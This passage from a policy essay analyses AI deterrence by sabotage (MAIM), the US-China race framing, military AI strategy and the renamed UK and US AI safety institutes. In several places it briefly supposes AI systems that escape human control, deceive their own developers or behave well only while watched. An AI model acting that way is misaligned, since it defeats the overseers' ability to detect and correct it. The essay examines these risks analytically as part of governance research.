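Nonproliferation is a reasonable response to the risk of someone setting an AI agent loose, because it limits how many people have powerful models and the chips to run them. It does not stop an employee who already has access, and it becomes harder as better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

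Competitiveness seems to be the remedy least suited to its problem, gradual dependence on AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves say that people hand over decisions because they are competing, and an army that tries harder to compete will probably hand over more. A defender could reply that a lead gives people room to make decisions more slowly, but that hope has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's plan for a pause. Preventing gradual dependence seems to require rules that bind all competitors at once, such as a requirement that people practise running essential services without AI.

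### Which projects would justify sabotage?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is not squeamish about attacks on data centres. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that countries should agree to halt frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. The institute's David Abecassis nevertheless found MAIM unlikely to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

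1. Nobody can take the forbidden action without crossing the red line.
2. The other side can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the gain.
7. The state under threat responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thought the red lines were the main problem. Hendrycks had suggested drawing one at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that the decisive stage might take only days or weeks. Laboratories also automate research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps, each too small to justify an attack. An earlier line around the abilities that make automation possible is also hard to draw, because a model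 that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research, and because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis found this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding. The state could threaten other targets to get inspections, but that would be a more dangerous kind of coercion.

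In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold described how efforts to monitor rival AI projects could fail. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised American officials because it had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or assume that a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service is pursuing superintelligence. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to monitor. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to copy it, so monitoring could increase tension.

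False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence agencies were good at their jobs. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting fully automated research in a given year. Suppose also that the agencies would detect this 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report it in 5 per cent of the years when it had not happened. They would then raise a correct alarm in 1.8 per cent of years and a false one in 4.9 per cent. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and each false one might lead to an attack on a project that posed no threat.

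Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold. In most forecasts, they say, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

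The point about ambiguity is only partly convincing. When an electricity grid fails, everyone can see that something has happened, and the uncertainty is about the response. With automated research, a government would also be unsure whether anything had happened. The reply about speed is stronger, but it rests on forecasts of something nobody has seen.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Satellites and customs records can help monitor both. But such a line would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to keep.

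### Would the threat deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, both sides know who fired, and the side attacked keeps enough weapons to retaliate. They doubt that states could recognise the danger from an AI project, be confident that an attack on it would succeed, or even agree on the rules.

Another difference they list matters more for loss of control. A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone launches it, so a state can keep one in a silo for decades as a deterrent. An advanced AI might act on its own, so a state could be in danger just from having built one.

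The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make that choice more likely by promising massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are easy to sabotage because laboratory security is poor, supply chains are fragile and data centres are enormous. A government could prove its resolve by starting with mild measures and gradually escalating.

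Sabotage is less certain to stop a project for good. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them.

Delay may be too small a penalty to deter a state. Within weeks of the proposal, three analysts at RAND, a research institute that advises the American military, argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). If they are right, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop.

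Some simple algebra shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, and C what it loses, compared with never starting, if sabotage ends the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s)G − sC. The threat deters only when

s > G / (G + C).

A state that would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure will race unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of working. If it would gain 99 times as much, the threshold is 99 per cent. A rival can lower these thresholds by threatening more than the project, which increases what the state would lose, but such threats are the most likely to start a war.

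Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to part of this, which is that a threat can be useful even if it does not end the race. If rivals save their strongest threats for fully automated research, a state has a reason to choose slower methods that keep people involved, which are also less likely to lead to loss of control. But this works only if outsiders can tell the methods apart, so the problem of visibility remains.

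Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument, with China threatening an American project:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence;
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that China would attack, and delay American AI by at least six months;
- if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

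Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that events would follow the pattern Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. The estimates also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Both figures rest on one analyst's guesses, but the second is a reason to be less encouraged by the first.

### The danger of escalation

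Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories obsessively, unsure when the critical moment had come and afraid of acting too late. Mazarr later added in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent it, which would give both sides a reason to hurry.

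Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that a government that expects an attack once it gets close to superintelligence may decide to attack its rival before then. The rival can reason the same way, so the pressure to strike first could reinforce itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a rival's project even without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder with inspections would be safer than improvised attacks. They also reject the charge that sabotage is aggression, because they see the state trying to dominate everyone else as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defense.

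This argument is persuasive when the comparison is with an unrestrained race, but critics propose other arrangements. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make its society and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

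The choice between sabotage and resilience depends largely on how fast AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no country ever faces a single decisive moment. Loss of control would then show up first in limited accidents that governments could learn from. On that view, threatening data centres is dangerous and unnecessary. If automated research instead produced a sudden jump, there might be no small accidents to learn from, and a hardened data centre would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one. Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in the resilience programme, but only as one item in a long list.

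### Would a long standoff make AI less safe?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence as one alternative to racing. They accept that AGI may come soon and might be decisive, but argue that racing to build it would still be a mistake for any country.

Part of the argument is that a race leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long. A race also makes many safety tests less useful, because finding a dangerous system helps only if someone can then stop. The argument uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI stays below the level they know how to handle. Once a test shows that the next system will pass that level, the developer has to be able to wait.

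Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers that would remain even if AI were aligned and did what its users wanted: misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that leads to social collapse, and gradual dependence. Winning the AI race would also not necessarily let a country dominate others. A country gains a decisive advantage from its AI only if it keeps control of the AI, and the rapid progress that might create a large lead also makes losing control more likely.

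The paper summarises the argument with payoffs. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The paper lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

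The conclusion therefore needs further support, which they expect the other benefits of cooperation to provide. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Sabotage could have a similar effect by reducing the value of racing alone. With mutual restraint at 3, cutting that value from 3 to 2 also gives a threshold of 50 per cent. This requires much more trust than the 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example, but the payoffs are only meant to show how states rank the outcomes.

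Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not treat deterrence as a lasting solution. Attacks on large data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms or making better chips, so a project might eventually not need a large data centre. In a standoff, each state would also want AI that favoured its own side, policed its rivals and prevailed in a conflict, so developers might reward the power-seeking that makes a misaligned AI dangerous.

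They also offer the counterarguments that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and that a slower pace would leave more time to develop alignment methods and laws. They find the overall effect on misalignment unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer this objection directly, but they see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that leads to verified agreements, and a short standoff would do less harm of this kind. The objection is harder to answer if the inspections never begin and the standoff continues.

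Deterrence also stops development at the wrong point. In Carlsmith's model, development should halt when a system passes the level its developers can handle. Under MAIM, it halts when other states see something that alarms them, and a model could become uncontrollable well before anyone abroad noticed.

Whether the extra time is worth the risk of war depends on how hard alignment is. Delaney compares a war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race. A simplified version of the comparison treats nuclear war and failed alignment as equally bad, and assumes that a future shared with China is as good as one dominated by the United States. If a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 60 to 80 per cent, MAIM is worth a risk of war of up to 25 per cent (because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). If alignment is easy, and a slowdown raises the chance only from 90 to 95 per cent, the acceptable risk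 falls to about 5 per cent. So the people most worried about misalignment have the most reason to accept MAIM, provided that it does slow AI development.

### Adoption by late 2026

No government is known to have adopted MAIM by late 2026. Mazarr, writing early that year, saw no sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model.

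In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* said the United States still lacked a national AI deterrence strategy. It recommends one that would use penalties such as sanctions to deter other states from stealing American models or attacking American data centres. That strategy's purpose is almost the opposite of MAIM's, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted each country's AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

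Preparations for sabotage may exist in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little extra reason to spy on rival AI projects and plan attacks on them, because that is already their job. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, MAIM also works only if leaders already believe in it, and they cannot be deterred by a threat that no one has communicated to them.

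## The race with China as an argument in AI policy

No government seems to have adopted deterrence by sabotage, but American politicians and companies have argued for years that the United States must beat China at AI. They have used the argument to oppose safety rules, to raise military budgets, and to justify both tighter and looser controls on chip exports. If any security framing has displaced concern about losing control of AI, this one probably has. Quotations alone cannot prove it, because the safety rules that failed might have failed without the argument.

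### How the race became official policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence companies soon began to warn of a race, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, and said that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The same year, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race might itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

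The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence referred to China often in its 2019 report. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission. In another report in 2021, it called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Some officials who acted on these ideas had first worried about catastrophe. Jason Matheny, one of the people Transformer connects with the chip export controls of October 2022, had researched existential risk at Oxford before working for the commission. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the others. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes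 a similar shift, from preventing misuse of advanced AI in general in 2021 and 2022 to focusing on China as the country that might misuse it or reach AGI first.

This is the most direct evidence of displacement, because a narrower concern replaced an earlier, broader one. However, the earlier concern was mainly about misuse, and for a time the Biden administration kept watch on American developers while also trying to slow China down. A year after the export controls, Biden's executive order required those developers to report their test results.

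The Trump administration still talks of a race but defines winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, said winning means that the world runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can be part of winning. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration let Nvidia resume some sales to China the same summer it promised to win the race.

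### Company submissions and the 2025 Action Plan

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". (Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against racing to superintelligence.) The White House then invited suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

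The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) compares the companies' replies. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", objected to a patchwork of state laws, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote of maintaining American dominance, but used the rivalry partly to argue for safety work, asking for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

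The US federal government published its *AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there, but says the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

The plan also takes up a central problem in AI safety. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Its remedies include:

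- a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA;
- an event at which academics would test AI systems for transparency, control and security weaknesses;
- places to test new systems safely, and guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
- tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

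The plan's support for interpretability and control research is substantive, since the research could help with misalignment and the plan assigns it to particular offices. The stated reason for the research is military usefulness. Unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, so better control would let the armed forces use AI more fully. Harris and Harris had made a similar argument for control three months earlier.

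But the plan does not discuss an AI system that escapes its operators, and it does not require developers to pass any test before continuing. It instructs agencies across the government to remove obstacles, while its safety measures are research and voluntary cooperation. If researchers on a DARPA project found that nobody could control a new type of model, the plan would not require anyone to stop building it.

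### Safety rules as a gift to China

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

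People who fear AI have also used the race with China as an argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

Abiri calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice and says it assumes that the lead a country gains by deregulating will last, that the rules would slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed would do more for security than the rules would. Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and the second by citing research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness.

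A supporter of racing could use the first piece of evidence to argue the opposite, that a delay is most harmful to a country with a small lead. The second piece of evidence comes from industries very unlike AI. The kind of delay a rule would cause matters here.

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order a few hours before the ceremony, saying it might "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another possible reason, that several technology executives could not attend. Trump signed an order twelve days later. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Compliance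 is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. A 30-day review delays each model's release by a month, but the company can train the next model in the meantime, so the delays do not add up. The tenth model is also one month late, and China has gained one month in total. A rule that slowed research itself by 5 per cent would instead shrink the lead by 0.6 months every year and eliminate it in ten years. At 25 per cent, the lead would last two years.

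The China argument is weak against testing before release and much stronger against limits on research or training. That matters for loss of control because a dangerous system could escape while a company was still training it or using it internally, before any review began. The rules that would do most to prevent such an escape are also the most likely to reduce the lead over China.

### Moving the danger abroad

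In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly wrote in 2026 that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Bessent kept the word "safety" but used it to refer to which country makes the rules. An American standard might well be better, but an American model could still be misaligned.

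The Action Plan contains a milder example. It calls for testing whether American models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, partly because their dangers are "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". It also calls for checking adversaries' systems for backdoors "and other malicious behavior". Checking foreign software for hidden flaws is reasonable, but the plan does not call for the same agencies to check whether American models deceive their developers, even though the developers could be the first people harmed.

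If Chinese developers were more careless than American ones, that would be a serious reason to worry about them, but it would not make American laboratories safer. In the earlier arithmetic on racing, a government that believed its rival was careless would accept more than twice as much risk of catastrophe from its own project. Officials who attribute the danger to foreign developers may therefore think often about loss of control and still do less to prevent it at home.

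### Lower thresholds for military AI

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum to senior commanders. Its opening heading is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum calls the adoption of AI "a race", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

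Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth telling commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The quoted passage does not make clear whether "alignment" means the alignment of AI systems or agreement between military offices.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth was clearer. He listed testing and evaluation, along with contracting and data sharing, among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", and promised to blow them up. The Drell panel had wanted anyone who called a nuclear weapon safe to have to prove it, whereas Hegseth's language puts the burden of proof on those who want more tests, though some military testing is surely slow for no good reason.

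*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts military AI with Chauncey Starr's approach to nuclear risk. Starr was a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. He suggested that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in ordinary life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts would measure the risk, and in a democracy the public and its representatives would decide how much was acceptable.

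Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations now invoke an arms race and speculative existential dangers to justify using AI in defence before it meets the standards required of other military equipment. In their view, these groups also borrow established terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) but drop the demanding methods behind them.

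On this account, people who warn of superintelligence have helped to displace safety by drawing attention away from whether existing systems are reliable. The charge does not fit everyone who gives such warnings. Gladstone's 2024 plan, for example, proposed licences and limits on training, not faster adoption. A targeting system can also be unreliable without people having lost control of it. But an army that stops testing for ordinary faults is unlikely to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being watched.

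### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

China's public plans still give little support to the claim that it is racing to build AGI. Its main national AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals.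 Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reach the same view. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

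Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and notes that in 2023 China dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content rules. China is plainly competing in AI, but there is no public sign that it is racing to superintelligence.

This evidence is limited because a secret project would not appear in a published plan and because several of these sources are not independent of one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their claim that Americans built most of the race narrative.

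The race narrative could also become self-fulfilling. A participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

### Three dangers of a race, and a case for speed

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The simplest is that it could lose, since at most one country can win and the winner may not be the country that started the race.

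The next risk is war. A race would encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, and would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each government could believe it was stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The paper acknowledges one reason for doubt, which is that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war to prevent it. But the same disbelief would leave them unprepared for loss of control.

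Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI would carry the danger of losing control of the technology itself. It would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on alignment, and it would keep problems secret. It would also give great influence to the least careful developer, because if ten laboratories could each build a dangerous system and nine decided to wait, the tenth would determine whether one was built.

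The paper recommends sharing safety methods with rivals, because no country gains when another loses control of a superintelligence. In the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes an AI system do what its users want could also make it a better weapon, while a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

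The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends developing AGI quickly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Faster development would shorten that dangerous period. AGI might then help by simulating a crisis and showing leaders how the other side is likely to interpret a threat or a blockade.

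The argument depends on rivals being able to see one another's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps acknowledges that a country that lets others see its work may lose out to one that doesn't. A race makes this problem worse because hiding a breakthrough protects the lead. Kreps also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so by "faster" Kreps meant something less abrupt than someone who expects AGI within two or three years would mean.

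The more serious gap for loss of control is that Kreps treats AGI as a tool for prediction and planning that people direct. The chapter considers systems that make mistakes and leaders who trust them too much, but not a system with goals of its own. Shortening the period of uncertainty could be beneficial if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it would also reduce the time researchers have to solve it.

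### Would the rules have failed anyway?

Transformer and Abiri follow the argument through documents, speeches and interviews. The tag counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe only wording. None of this work isolates the framing's effect on policy. A good test would show similar groups of legislators the same safety bill, with and without a warning about China, and compare their votes.

It is possible, though, to look at particular decisions and ask whether the China argument prevailed.

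| Decision | Use of the China argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opponents said it would help China | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| Biden's executive order, January 2025 | Sacks cited a new Chinese model | Trump revoked it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Supporters said America would otherwise lose the race | House passed it, but it never became law |
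| Review of models before release, 2026 | Trump said it could endanger the lead | Trump signed a voluntary version after twelve days |

The argument did not consistently determine policy. California's legislators passed SB 1047 despite it, and Governor Gavin Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Congress did not enact the ban on state rules. The 2026 order was due to be voluntary, so Trump did not remove any compulsory requirement by postponing it.

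The timing is evidence against the 'race with China' argument having led Trump to revoke Biden's order. He revoked it on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed the president had been right, but the decision had already been made, so R1 can hardly have been the reason for it.

Commercial interest explains much of the rest. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support. Companies also used similar arguments before anyone in government worried about AGI. Zuckerberg's warning in 2018 came during a dispute about privacy, and Abiri notes that competitiveness was used as an argument against regulation before AI policy existed. Without a Chinese rival, the same companies would presumably have talked about jobs and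 investment instead.

Competition between companies can also weaken safety without government involvement. In the same volume as Kreps, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that companies once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain some but not all of the change, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Most of the competitive pressure came from other American companies.

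Officials may also neglect the risk of losing control of AI because they think AGI is far away, which gives them little reason to spend money on controlling it, whatever China does.

These explanations make it unlikely that the China argument alone defeated safety rules, but the argument still does harm. It gives legislators a patriotic reason to cast votes they would be embarrassed to cast for the sake of a company's profits. It also narrows the choices that politicians consider. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about whether the rivalry is a reason to sell chips to China or to withhold them, but in 2025 neither used it to argue that America should slow down.

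The best evidence that the argument has some force apart from commercial interest came in September 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, and that Trump rejected the idea because he saw AI as a contest with China. All three companies had earlier urged the government to protect America's lead, and had helped to spread the argument Trump used against them. Other companies still wanted speed, and Zuckerberg had called in August for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But if commercial interest had been the whole explanation, a change of mind by three of the leading companies should have counted for more.

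## The British and American AI safety institutes after their change of name

It is hard to separate the effect of a security framing from that of commercial pressure by looking at only one country, but Britain and the United States allow a rough comparison. Each government announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 each government removed "safety" from its institute's name. By the end of 2026 the British institute was advising the prime minister that humans might lose control of AI, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

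### What the two governments announced

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks, all of which are forms of misuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's scientists, but it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", which can be true only if bias had been a small part of that work.

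The press release does not mention losing control of AI. Kyle raised it ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Near the end of the letter, after a page about weapons and crime, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks not only from malicious people but also "from the models themselves". Anyone who read only these two documents would have expected loss of control to fade from the institute's work.

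Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had worked on defining the risks of AI and advising people how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make voluntary agreements with developers and go on testing models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the state of international competition in AI and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"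 of American technology by foreign governments, two jobs that have little to do with safety.

People disagree about how much changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) sees a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's statement supports both readings, because under it the centre would keep testing but for different reasons.

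Whether a focus on "demonstrable" risks covers loss of control depends on what counts as a demonstration. Testers can show that a model helps with cyberattacks by having it attack a practice network. They cannot show in this way that a future system would escape all human control, and an actual escape would demonstrate the risk too late to prevent it. But they can already show some behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, such as ignoring an instruction or misleading testers, so a focus on demonstrable risks need not exclude misalignment. Lutnick's examples left misalignment out, and the statement's one reference to "covert, malicious behavior" concerns models made by adversaries. An American model that deceived its own developers would come within the centre's remit only under a general promise to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from any country.

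### The complaint about bias

In Britain the main criticism was that the institute had narrowed its agenda. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. He saw a pivot from "safety" to "national security" that came just after Britain had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. AI Now expected the partnership with the defence ministry to turn the government's attention to using frontier models in defence, although these models have security weaknesses. The worry behind both statements is real, because an institute that studies only catastrophes will not notice biased systems that can already wrongly deny people a loan or a benefit.

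The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, answered that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle told the Commons committee that the technology department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination by AI. This division of labour was sensible, but it relied on the department, which Andy Burnham broke up in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. The government's fact sheet does not specify who will take over the work on bias.

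The AI Security Institute kept some research on AI and society. Its staff published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and in June 2026 the institute released a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. The critics were right that the agenda narrowed, but it doesn't follow that work on loss of control suffered, because dropping one subject leaves more time and money for the others.

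### Britain's research on loss of control

The British institute studied loss of control before its name included "security". Its founding paper in 2023 listed loss of control as one of four subjects for testing, along with dangerous uses of AI, effects on society, and the safety and security of the systems themselves. The British case can therefore show whether a concern already present in government survived the change of name.

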